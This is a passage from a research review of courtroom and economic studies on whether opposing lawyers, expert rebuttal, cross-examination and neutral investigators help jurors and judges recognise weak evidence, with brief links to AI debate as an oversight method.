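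Lawyers within the same office also get different results. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied 76 public defenders in the Las Vegas area, whose office assigned them 11,866 felony cases at random. Defendants whose lawyer ranked at the 90th percentile were 14 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those whose lawyer ranked at the 10th. Defendants whose lawyer had ten years' experience spent 17% less time in custody on average than those with a first-year lawyer, but the rank of a lawyer's law school made no clear difference.

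*Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared co-defendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of prison by 22% compared with court-appointed private lawyers. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied less serious charges in Texas and found that moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by six percentage points. The better lawyers tended to have less experience.

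Most of these differences probably arose outside the courtroom. Trials were rare in Las Vegas, and the Texas study measured dismissals. In Philadelphia, having a public defender made a defendant 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty but hardly changed the chance of conviction on at least one charge. Public defenders may therefore have been better at negotiating a lesser charge than at persuading jurors. But both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury to decide, so a lawyer's reputation for winning trials may also help clients who never go to trial.

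## Do opposing experts and cross-examination help jurors recognise weak evidence?

When a case depends on science, a lawyer can cross-examine the other side's expert or call a second expert who disagrees. Jurors must then decide whom to believe, much like the judge in an AI debate.

American courts assume that cross-examination and opposing evidence help jurors recognise weak evidence. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) explains that if a judge let some through, the Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury. The Court called these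 "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

Cross-examination and opposing experts can only expose a flaw if someone on the other side notices it, and lawyers often don't. Austin describes an experiment in which employment lawyers read about a psychologist's study that was either sound or flawed. Whether it was sound or flawed, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it. Only about one in 20 of those lawyers objected to the study's validity, and only half of the ones who did named the right flaw. Opposing experts do better. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that they identify the flaws when a lawyer asks them to testify against a flawed study.

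Jurors notice few flaws in scientific evidence without help. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, tested three flawed versions of a study. One had no control group, one had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), and in one the researcher's expectations could have influenced the findings. Participants rated only the version without a control group lower than the sound study. Jurors may also trust scientific evidence more because it is presented in court. Austin cites a finding that mock jurors were less critical of the same evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed that evidence admitted by a judge was valid.

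### Adding an opposing expert

Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment is the most direct test of whether an opposing expert helps. Members of the public read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described a study. Depending on the version, the study was sound, lacked a control group, or had a confound because the researchers hadn't varied the order of interview items. The prosecution either called no expert, called one who ignored the defence expert's method, or called one who addressed it. Opposing experts made the participants more sceptical of expert testimony, but no better at telling a sound study from a flawed one.

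Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert. It made no difference whether that expert discussed the method, or whether the defence expert's study was sound. The prosecution's expert didn't help jurors notice either flaw. Jurors seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself rather than the reasons for it. A prosecutor would therefore gain as much from calling an expert against a sound defence study as against a flawed one.

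An opposing expert can also undo what jurors have learned from the first one. Austin describes an earlier experiment by Cutler and Penrod in which a single expert on eyewitness memory helped mock jurors distinguish identifications made in good conditions from those made in bad ones. When a second expert stressed the limits of research on eyewitness memory, jurors became worse at this and more sceptical of the identification. Even an unopposed expert often makes jurors more sceptical without making them more discerning. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of pre-1995 experiments in which such experts made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of 12 studies, but more sensitive to witnessing conditions in only two of the eight that could test for it.

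Levett and Kovera looked for the reasons in a second experiment, published in 2009, in which people watched a sexual harassment trial. The opposing expert again made jurors more sceptical. According to Kovera, seeing two experts disagree made jurors think that experts are hired guns and that scientists have not reached a consensus, and these beliefs explained their scepticism. The second belief resembles the mistake Koehler found in people who read one comment from each side of an issue on which economists largely agreed. Both beliefs are reasonable in general, but neither gives a juror a reason to trust one expert over the other.

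Jurors in the second experiment were also a little sensitive to the quality of the evidence. When the opposing expert addressed the method, they rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without, and thought the expert who presented it more competent, but their verdicts didn't differ. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* similarly found that participants could tell strong expert testimony from weak, but their verdicts didn't consistently reflect the difference. A study that measures only ratings of the evidence may therefore overstate how much an opponent improves decisions.

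### Questioning the expert's method

Cross-examination might avoid this problem because jurors hear the answers from the expert being questioned, without a second expert to distrust. In an experiment Austin and Kovera published in 2015, students heard an expert describe research on eyewitness identification done with or without a control group. The cross-examiner either questioned the expert's method at length or attacked only the expert's credentials. Students who heard the questions about method rated the sound research as more valid than the flawed research. Those who heard the attack on credentials gave both high ratings.

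The result is encouraging but limited. Even without help, students gave somewhat lower ratings to research with no control group, so the questions strengthened a distinction they could already partly make. They may also have learned about control groups on their psychology courses.

Austin then tried less obvious flaws with jury-eligible adults, in an experiment later published by Chorn (Austin's later surname) and Kovera. Participants watched a 75-minute video of a trial in which a man sued a school board for negligently placing him in remedial classes as a child. A psychologist had tested his intelligence. There were three versions of her evidence:

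- The test was highly reliable, with scores of 0.90 to 0.96 on measures where 1 is perfect, and she had tested every child without knowing what results to expect.
- The test was just as reliable, but she had tested only children whom the school thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have affected the scores.
- She had no such expectations, but the reliability scores were only 0.70 to 0.76.

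In some versions, a lawyer or the judge asked questions that led the expert to explain reliability and bias and apply both to her own test. Where her expectations could have affected the scores, she admitted that this could make the test invalid. In the other versions, a lawyer asked about topics such as her fee, her past mistakes and whether tests can measure intelligence.

The informed questions did not help the 192 mock jurors judge either flaw, according to *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, Palo Alto University's summary of the published experiment. When Austin asked whether the psychologist had known what score to expect, 80% of jurors answered correctly, so most remembered the fact but either didn't see why it mattered or didn't think it mattered much. The result for reliability is less worrying. Austin describes the lower reliability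 scores as acceptable, so jurors who didn't mark the test down for them may have been right.

The most likely reason the two experiments disagree is that they tested different types of flaw. A missing control group is easy to explain, because most people can see that a result means little without something to compare it with. It is harder to accept that an honest professional's expectations could distort a test score. An earlier experiment supports this explanation, because informed questions didn't help students recognise a study with poor construct validity, meaning that it did not properly measure what it was supposed to. However, the studies also differed in their cases and in how long the questioning lasted, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

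Cross-examination may work better on eyewitnesses than on experts. Austin cites a 1979 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson in which leading questions made mock jurors believe accurate eyewitnesses more and mistaken ones less. This may be because jurors know from experience how someone sounds when struggling to remember, but few know what a good intelligence test looks like.

Questions can also damage the credibility of an expert who has done nothing wrong. In another experiment that Austin describes, the cross-examiner in a rape trial opened with a question that attacked the expert's credibility. Students then found the expert less credible, even if the expert denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not affect the credibility of the alleged victim.

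### Does a rebuttal lower trust only when the evidence is weak?

Fingerprint evidence is a useful test of rebuttal because the public tends to trust it too much. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a simulated robbery case. Some heard a prosecution expert link the defendant to a fingerprint, and some of these also heard a defence expert. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the research centre that funded the experiment, gives the share of each group that voted to convict:

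| What participants heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who found that the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

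The prosecution expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points, and a defence expert who flatly contradicted the match lowered it by 44 points. The general warning about the method lowered the rate by only 18 points, although it was the only rebuttal that taught jurors something they could apply to other fingerprint cases.

These reactions also depended on which mistaken verdict jurors thought was worse. After hearing that the print was too poor to compare, people who thought wrongful acquittals worse than wrongful convictions put the chance of guilt at 69% on average, compared with about 55% for everyone else. This gap nearly disappeared when the defence expert said the print wasn't the defendant's.

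Mitchell and Garrett didn't vary the quality of the prosecution's evidence, so their results can't show whether a rebuttal discredits a sound fingerprint match less than a weak one. Jurors had little way to check which expert was right, so an incompetent defence expert might have been as effective as a competent one.

Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, tested cross-examination rather than an opposing expert. Jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after a lawyer asked whether the analysis relied on subjective interpretation and whether the dentist had been exposed to information that could have biased the result. These questions are fair, but a drop in credibility alone could mean that jurors became more sceptical in general, rather than better at telling weak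 evidence from strong.

The experiment in Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) presented one strong expert and one weak one, with 55 students as mock jurors. Cross-examination lowered the weak expert's credibility. But Austin points out that the lawyers questioned the weak expert about method and the strong expert about credentials. Questions about method might have hurt the strong expert just as much, so including both a strong and a weak expert is not enough to settle whether cross-examination helps jurors recognise weak evidence.

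The best answer comes from experiments that present the same criticism against both sound and flawed evidence. In Levett and Kovera's first experiment, the opposing expert lowered jurors' trust whether the evidence was sound or flawed. Jurors got better at telling the two apart only in the experiments on missing control groups, and the improvement was clearer in their ratings than in their verdicts.

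### Neutral experts and joint testimony

Some courts try to make experts less partisan. A judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. In concurrent testimony, each side still hires its own expert, but the two write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together and can question each other about the points still in dispute. The Civil Jury Project (2016) notes that concurrent testimony is common in Australia, though not in jury trials there.

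Testifying together doesn't seem to make experts less biased. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced students assess whether a mock defendant was criminally responsible. Experts for the prosecution rated the defendant as much more responsible than experts for the defence did, by 1.87 standard deviations. The gap was about as large when experts testified together as under the usual procedure, and it didn't shrink as the case went on. Part of the gap reflects the experts' existing views, because the researchers matched them to the side they already favoured, much as real lawyers look for sympathetic experts.

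By contrast, when the court appointed the experts, their earlier leanings towards the prosecution or defence did not affect their ratings, according to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Appointing a neutral expert may therefore improve the testimony, even if jurors don't become better at judging it.

There is little evidence that they do. In Austin and Kovera's experiment, jurors were no better at judging the research when the court had appointed the expert, although only 71% noticed who had hired the expert. Austin also describes a 1991 experiment by Brekke and colleagues in which the expert either testified for the prosecution and answered lawyers' questions, or worked for the court and answered the judge's. Jurors found the trial with the partisan expert more interesting and remembered more of the testimony. They may have listened less carefully to the neutral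 expert because they assumed the testimony would be fair.

Results for concurrent testimony are mixed. In an experiment described in the project report, people watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. Under the usual procedure, jurors tended to side with the expert who had better credentials, however strong the evidence was, but credentials made no difference when testimony was concurrent. Jurors were sensitive to the strength of the evidence overall, but the report doesn't describe any increase in sensitivity from concurrent testimony.

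Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, also used an insanity case, with 150 people from a jury pool. Neither concurrent testimony nor court-appointed experts changed the verdicts, and concurrent testimony didn't improve understanding. People's existing views of the insanity defence mattered more than how they heard the evidence. The two findings can both be true, because concurrent testimony may stop jurors from relying on credentials without helping them understand the science or set aside their own opinions.

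### Teaching jurors what a sound study looks like

A more direct approach is to teach jurors what to look for. The Court's third safeguard, an instruction on the burden of proof, covers how sure jurors must be but not how to recognise a bad study. Many jurors don't understand the instruction. In one survey that Austin cites, fewer than a third of jurors in criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case.

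When Austin wrote in 2013, nobody had published an experiment on instructions about scientific validity, so the closest evidence is from instructions about eyewitnesses. In one experiment, a standard American instruction helped jurors distinguish good viewing conditions from bad ones if they heard it before the evidence, but only made them more sceptical if they heard it afterwards. Hearing it first may have helped because jurors knew what to look for in the evidence. But in a second experiment by the same researchers, the instruction only made jurors more sceptical, and a version rewritten to resemble an expert's testimony had no effect.

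Opposing experts may help more when they use visual demonstrations. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera in which the opposing expert used one to show jurors the flaws in a study and explain how they undermined its conclusions. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. It suggests that an opponent can help jurors judge evidence, provided that the explanation connects each flaw to the conclusion. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, had less success with changes meant to counter jurors' attitudes and their reliance on credentials, and concluded that these changes might have potential but needed more research.

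### Would real juries do better?

One objection is that mock jurors don't experience anything like a trial. Participants in Levett and Kovera's first experiment read a transcript, and many experiments still use short texts. *The Message or the Messenger*, from 2025, gave mock jurors brief summaries of testimony from 11 witnesses and a photograph of the expert. Real jurors sit through days of evidence, discuss it with each other and know that their verdict will affect somebody's life.

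Showing jurors the trial on video doesn't seem to be enough to help them recognise weak evidence. An opposing expert still made jurors who watched the trial more sceptical, and a 75-minute video didn't help them understand why an examiner's expectations matter. But those jurors didn't deliberate, and a juror who understands a flaw might explain it to the others.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether cross-examination helps jurors recognise weak evidence. In the study, 192 students in 32 juries of six listened to a trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. One expert presented a strong study on rats, and the other presented a weak one that had no control group and gave the rats the chemicals in an unrealistic way. The researchers varied which side had the strong study. All the students heard lawyers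 question both experts about credentials and payment, and half also heard questions exposing the weak study's flaws. The table shows how credible the students found each expert on a six-point scale.

| Questions to the weak expert | Expert rated | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and payment only | Strong | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| | Weak | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Also the study's flaws | Strong | 4.52 | 5.07 |
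| | Weak | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Before deliberating, even students who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. After half an hour or less of discussion, they trusted the strong expert more and the weak one less, so they had become more sensitive to the quality of the testimony rather than more sceptical of experts in general. About 80% of their comments about the experts concerned the substance of the testimony. This is the best evidence that experiments without deliberation underestimate juries.

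The evidence on verdicts is weaker. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation made individual jurors more accurate after questions about the flaws, but not after questions about credentials alone. That conclusion depends on their statistical model, since the plain averages rose by about 1.2 points in both groups, on a 22-point scale combining verdict and confidence. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the strong study. About a fifth couldn't agree in the time allowed, so roughly as many juries must have reached the wrong verdict as the right one.

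Juries were also more likely to reach the right verdict if a larger share of their comments concerned the experts' credentials, payment and similar matters. The researchers had made the credentials equally good, so these comments gave no information about which expert was right. The comments may simply have helped students who had already recognised the better study persuade the rest.

Weak evidence could also be harder to recognise in real trials than in mock ones, where the script states the facts that reveal the flaw. In *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, Martire and van Golde (2026) examined the reports and testimony of several experts from different fields in an Australian criminal case. The evidence was detailed, but it often lacked the information needed to judge how able and consistent the experts were, and much of the other information relevant to evaluating them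 was cursory or generic. This was only one case, but jurors elsewhere would have trouble filling such gaps because, as *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* points out, they get little or no chance to question experts.

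## Are two opposed advocates better than one adviser or a neutral investigator?

Jurors can weigh only what they are presented with, and in an adversarial trial the people presenting it have usually taken a side. A judge could instead rely on a single adviser or a neutral investigator. Economists have worked out conditions under which opposed advocates should serve a decision-maker better, and experimenters have tested some of those conditions.

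### When rivals reveal everything

The economists Milgrom and Roberts set out the classic argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the interested parties can hide facts but can't lie about them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they disclose.

Suppose a resident accuses a factory of polluting a well. Of six equally important documents, four support the resident and two support the factory, and both lawyers have all six. The judge is naive and sides with whoever shows more documents. If only the factory's lawyer appears, the judge sees only the two documents that support the factory, and the factory wins. If the resident's lawyer also appears and shows the other four, the judge correctly rules against the factory, without needing to know how many documents there were or that either lawyer was biased.

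A shrewder judge who knew that there were six documents would not need the resident's lawyer. The judge could count every missing document against the factory, so its lawyer would gain nothing by hiding any. Competition is therefore most useful to decision-makers who lack this knowledge or shrewdness. But Milgrom and Roberts found that it protects them only if the parties' interests are opposed enough that every important fact helps one side. For example, if the judge could fine both parties, both lawyers would hide a document showing that the resident and the factory had each dumped chemicals.

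The argument also fails when the lawyers have unequal access to the evidence. If the resident's lawyer has only one of the four damaging documents, the judge sees two documents for the factory and one against it, and clears the factory. The same happens if the lawyer has all four but sees the importance of only one, and the experiment with employment lawyers suggests that this oversight is common when the evidence is scientific. If the judge can't check documents, either lawyer can also invent more.

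### Selected evidence and prejudiced jurors

Evidence costs money to produce, and each side shows only what best supports its case. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a prejudiced jury that treats this selected evidence as a random sample. They showed that the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

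A simplified version shows how the errors can cancel. Suppose a water test points to the factory 60% of the time. The jury estimates that percentage, and the damages rise in proportion to its estimate. Each side pays for its own tests and shows only the results that help its case. If tests cost both sides the same and both have the same amount at stake, they have an incentive to run the same number. With 25 tests each, the resident's lawyer can expect to show 15 results against the factory, and the factory's lawyer 10 in its favour. The jury pools these results without correcting for this selection and gets 15/25, or 60%, which is correct.

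Now suppose the jurors are prejudiced against the factory, as if they had already seen three results against it. The resident's lawyer then stops after 20 tests and shows 12 results, because further tests would no longer be worth their cost. Counting the three imaginary results, the jury again weighs 15 results against the factory and 10 in its favor.

The cancelling depends on equal costs. If p is the true percentage, and a test costs the resident R and the factory F, the jury's estimate is:

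estimate = (p/R) / (p/R + (1 − p)/F)

When R and F are equal, this equals p. If a test costs the resident twice as much, the estimate falls from 60% to about 43%, and the evidence seems to favour the factory. A less skilful lawyer, who needs more tests to produce the same effect, has the same disadvantage. The prejudice also no longer cancels out if it is worth more than 15 results, because the resident's lawyer then produces nothing and the jury's estimate stays too high.

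None of this works if the jury can't tell a real test from an invented one and inventing one is free. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet model parties who can falsify evidence at a cost. In their model, each party exaggerates less when both testify, so an opponent still helps somewhat, but the judge has to allow for exaggeration.

### What silence tells a judge

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who listens to two parties (the adversarial procedure) with one who investigates alone (the inquisitorial procedure). Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses if neither side proves its case.

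To see why, suppose the factory is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If it is innocent, it has an 80% chance of proving its innocence, because it keeps good records. If it is guilty, the resident has only a 30% chance of proving its guilt. The arbitrator should rule against the factory when neither side has proof, since an innocent factory would probably have had some. This rule gives the right result whenever the factory is guilty and 80% of the time when it is innocent, or 90% overall. Suppose instead that a neutral investigator finds proof 55% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, and otherwise tosses a coin. The investigator is right 77.5% of the time.

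Unequal information helps the arbitrator here, but only because the arbitrator knows which side has more information. An arbitrator who wrongly put the burden of proof on the resident would be right 65% of the time, well below the investigator's rate. A lay judge facing an unfamiliar technical question often can't tell which side should have been able to prove which claims.

An earlier version of the paper (1997) adds that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, but the same isn't true of the investigator's information. One reason is that when a party would almost certainly have found any favourable evidence, its failure to produce any strongly suggests that none exists.

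### Who has a reason to look?

In the work discussed so far, the parties mostly already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get people to search for evidence when an employer can reward them only for the resulting decision, not for their effort.

A regulator can fine a factory, subsidise it or leave it alone. If there are reasons for both a fine and a subsidy, they cancel out and the regulator does nothing. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the findings lead to action has no incentive, after finding a reason for a fine, to look for a reason for a subsidy, because finding one would lose the bonus. Paying the bonus for inaction is no better, because an investigator who searched and found nothing looks the same as one who never searched. It is easier to hire two advocates, one for the fine and one for the subsidy, and pay each for winning.

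This case for advocates is weaker if the employer can check the investigator's work directly and pay for thoroughness. It also fails if one advocate can't afford to search or is bad at it. The studies of randomly assigned lawyers showed that advocates differ considerably in their results.

Adding an opponent can reduce the information a judge receives. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, a party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with more advisers. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) presents a model in which letting each side cross-examine the other makes decisions worse, partly because both sides become less likely to gather information.

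Taking a side also changes how advocates see the evidence. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that law students became biased towards their assigned side within 40 minutes. Simon, in *The Adversarial Bias*, argues that the role distorts advocates' beliefs and judgments as well as their reading of the evidence. This bias may make them search harder, but it can also make them sincerely believe in a bad case, so a judge can't rely on signs of insincerity.

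### Competing advisers in the laboratory

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested with human participants whether having an opponent makes an adviser more informative. A ball was drawn from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. An adviser earned money only if the receiver guessed red. The adviser couldn't lie, but could choose which detector's reading the receiver would see. The accurate detector always showed the true colour, while the noisy one showed red for every red ball and for one blue ball in five.

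A receiver with no help should guess blue, and will be right 70% of the time. With the noisy detector, the receiver is right 86% of the time and guesses red 44% of the time. With the accurate detector, the receiver guesses red only 30% of the time. A lone adviser should therefore choose the noisy detector, because it leads to more red guesses, and most did.

In the other version, a second adviser earned money if the receiver guessed blue, saw the first detector's reading and could reply with a detector that was noisy in the opposite direction. If both advisers use noisy detectors and the receiver draws the right conclusions, the receiver is right 94% of the time and guesses red only 24% of the time. The first adviser would have done better with the accurate detector, so in theory competition should lead to complete honesty.

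Receivers got more information from two advisers and earned more. But the first adviser still favoured the noisy detector. It earned them about as much as the accurate one, because the second adviser and the receiver didn't always respond in the way that would have punished its use. Most of the improvement came from the second adviser's information rather than from any change in the first adviser's behaviour. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a second adviser tells the judge something new than that the threat of a reply keeps the first one honest.

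Those receivers could trust the readings, but *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) studied advisers whose claims nobody could check. Receivers again got more information from two advisers than from one, but how much more depended on whether each adviser shared the receiver's interests on some part of the question. Wholly opposed advisers have no such shared interests. Wu and Ye also cite an experiment in which a legislature did not get significantly more information from several committees than from one, perhaps because the extra advice was confusing.

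### Hearing only one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people who know they have heard only one side allow for what is missing. Students read about six legal cases, including one in which a drugstore had a union representative arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor. Some read both sides' arguments, and others read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's. They then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff.

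The instructions repeatedly reminded students who saw only one side's arguments that they were missing the other side's. The missing arguments were easy to guess, because neither side added facts to the background that everyone had read. Even so, students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who saw both predicted 11.3.

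Hearing one side also made people more confident. Each student gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number, and the ranges were narrower after hearing one side (10.4 votes wide) than after hearing both (11.1). Predictions were off by an average of 22 percentage points after hearing only the plaintiff's arguments, compared with 18 points after hearing both sides. Hearing only the defendant's arguments did not make predictions less accurate.

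When actors delivered longer arguments on video to 203 other students, the bias was larger. The students predicted an average of 12.6 votes after hearing the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after hearing the defendant's and 9.9 after hearing both. They were again more confident after hearing only one side, though the difference in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

The harm was greatest in close cases with persuasive arguments on both sides, which are also the cases where a judge most needs help. But accuracy here meant predicting other readers' votes. If both sides together had misled those readers, a student who predicted their mistake would have counted as accurate.

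Asking students about the side they had not seen removed much of the bias. In a final experiment, half the students had to say, before making a prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The gap between those who had seen the plaintiff's side and those who had seen the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. These students expected the missing arguments to be nearly as strong as the ones they had read, so Brenner and colleagues think the others had failed to consider the missing side. In AI experiments that compare debate with consultancy, some of the benefit of an opponent may likewise come from reminding the judge that there is another side.

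### When a weak reply backfires

A weak opposing argument can leave listeners more confident in the first side than if they had heard no opposing argument. In four experiments on disputes, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a case people judged to be weak support for its side when presented alone often made listeners more confident in the other side. This was more likely when the side that spoke first had made a strong case.

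Their explanation is that listeners expect each side to present a biased summary of the evidence, so when the resident's lawyer makes a weak case, they infer that there is probably nothing better. When listeners knew that a weak case was unbiased, it moved them in the intended direction. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) later formalized this reasoning. In its model, weak evidence backfires only if listeners expect the speaker to want to persuade them and to pick the strongest evidence available.

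The inference is sensible when the advocate is competent and has seen all the evidence, but it misleads the judge when the advocate has missed the best argument or never had access to the documents that support it. In the well example, a resident's lawyer who shows one minor document could leave the judge more certain of the factory's innocence than if the lawyer had presented nothing. The economic models in which a naive judge simply adds up the evidence leave out this effect, so they understate the danger of unequal skill.

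### Can opposing lawyers offset a judge's bias?

Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested whether adversarial presentation protects a defendant from a decision-maker who already expects a conviction. Damaska describes the experiment in detail in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. College students judged whether a man in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence, after the researchers had led half of them to expect that he was guilty. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half pointing to guilt and half to innocence. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read 25 of the statements and a student at a table marked "defense" read the rest. In the other version, one person read all 50, still in two groups.

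Among judges without that expectation, it made no significant difference who read the statements. Biased judges found the defendant guilty more often when a single person read everything. The gap was widest halfway through, when they had heard only the statements suggesting guilt. They may have accepted these statements from a neutral reader but discounted them from a prosecutor, for the reason McKenzie and colleagues give.

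Damaska objected that the judges took every statement as true, which made the exercise closer to closing arguments than to the presentation of evidence. He also objected that there was no correct answer, and that the judges who resisted the expectation of guilt may have been wrong. His third objection was that the neutral condition was unlike a European court, where the judge questions witnesses instead of just listening. The experiment shows that an opponent can reduce the influence of an expectation. Whether that makes verdicts more accurate depends on how often the expectation is right.

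### What reaches the judge

The same researchers then studied how lawyers search for facts and which ones they pass on. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a rising price, and chose which to send to the judge. Some represented a client and believed they would earn more if the client won. Others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled how many of the available facts favoured each party, and paired the students' choices.

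| Lawyers in the pair | Balance of facts found | Balance of facts sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both serve the court | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| | 25–75 | About 25–75 |
| Both serve clients | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| One serves a client (listed first), one serves the court | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| | 75–25 | 88–12 |

A lone partisan always slanted the evidence towards the client. With two opposing partisans, the slants cancelled out when the facts were balanced, much as in Froeb and Kobayashi's model. When the facts favoured one side, the two partisans together made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

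This happened because, against a partisan opponent, lawyers with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, while lawyers with the stronger case bought only 17. About 7 of the weaker side's facts (a quarter) would favour it, compared with about 13 of the stronger side's (three-quarters). If each side shows only its favourable facts, the weaker side supplies 7 of the 20, or 35%, which is very close to what happened. In the simplified model of the jury, both sides searched equally hard, so this distortion didn't arise.

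Lind and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the facts that lawyers find may be unrepresentative by chance, and extra effort by the side with the weaker case guards against that. But the extra effort also pulls the evidence towards the middle, whether or not the truth lies there. A judge who wanted at least 70% of the facts to point to guilt would convict on the original evidence but acquit on the facts that two partisans sent. This bias may be good in a criminal court, where wrongful convictions are the worse mistake, but it is less attractive when both mistakes are equally bad. It resembles the false balance that Koehler studied.

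Partisans weren't more thorough overall either. They searched harder than the court's helpers only when most of the facts were against them, and about 18 to 20 different facts reached the judge under every arrangement.

### When a neutral investigator does better

The lawyers who served the court in that experiment reported faithfully, but this was easy because they had been told to be neutral and had no theory of their own. A real investigator has to decide what to look for. Damaska points out that a judge who questions witnesses must read the file first, forms a theory from it, and may then be more receptive to answers that fit, whereas a judge who listens to two lawyers can suspend judgment for longer. But lawyers who prepare witnesses can alter what they remember, both lawyers may prefer to leave out the same fact, and cross-examination can make a reliable witness seem unreliable.

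*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats the choice between opposed parties and a neutral investigator as a statistical problem. The parties have better information, but the judge sees only the most favourable piece of evidence from each. The investigator has less information but averages all of it. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure was always better.

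The extremes can mislead. If nine valuers put the damage to the well at between £40,000 and £60,000, with an average of £50,000, and a tenth puts it at £200,000, a judge who takes the midpoint of the highest and lowest figures awards £120,000, whereas the average of all ten is £65,000. But if no valuer is wildly wrong, and the parties can afford to consult far more valuers than the investigator can, the midpoint may be the better guide.

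Which procedure is better can also depend on the parties' wealth. In the model in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains), the adversarial procedure always achieves a given standard of justice at lower social cost. But each party can spend only what it has, so a poor defendant may investigate too little, and a state that controls all the spending can then do better.

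Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) compared the adversarial procedure with questioning by a neutral party, counting how often each revealed a hidden fact. The neutral questioner revealed it more often when only one party knew about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it, presumably because the opponent then knew what to ask about.

Two opposed advocates usually leave a judge better informed than a single biased adviser does, and both theory and experiments support this. The comparison with a neutral investigator is much closer, and fewer experiments have tested it. An opponent is most useful when it can see, or at least suspect, what the other side is hiding. In the well case, it is therefore more important for the resident's lawyer to get the factory's documents than to speak brilliantly, and American courts try to make this possible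 by requiring the parties to exchange evidence before a trial.

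## When does the correct answer win a discussion?

Even if two advocates present every relevant fact, the judge still has to recognise the better argument. Psychologists have studied how well people do this by giving small groups problems with known answers to solve together and observing whether a member who finds the correct answer persuades the others.

### Problems with a provable answer

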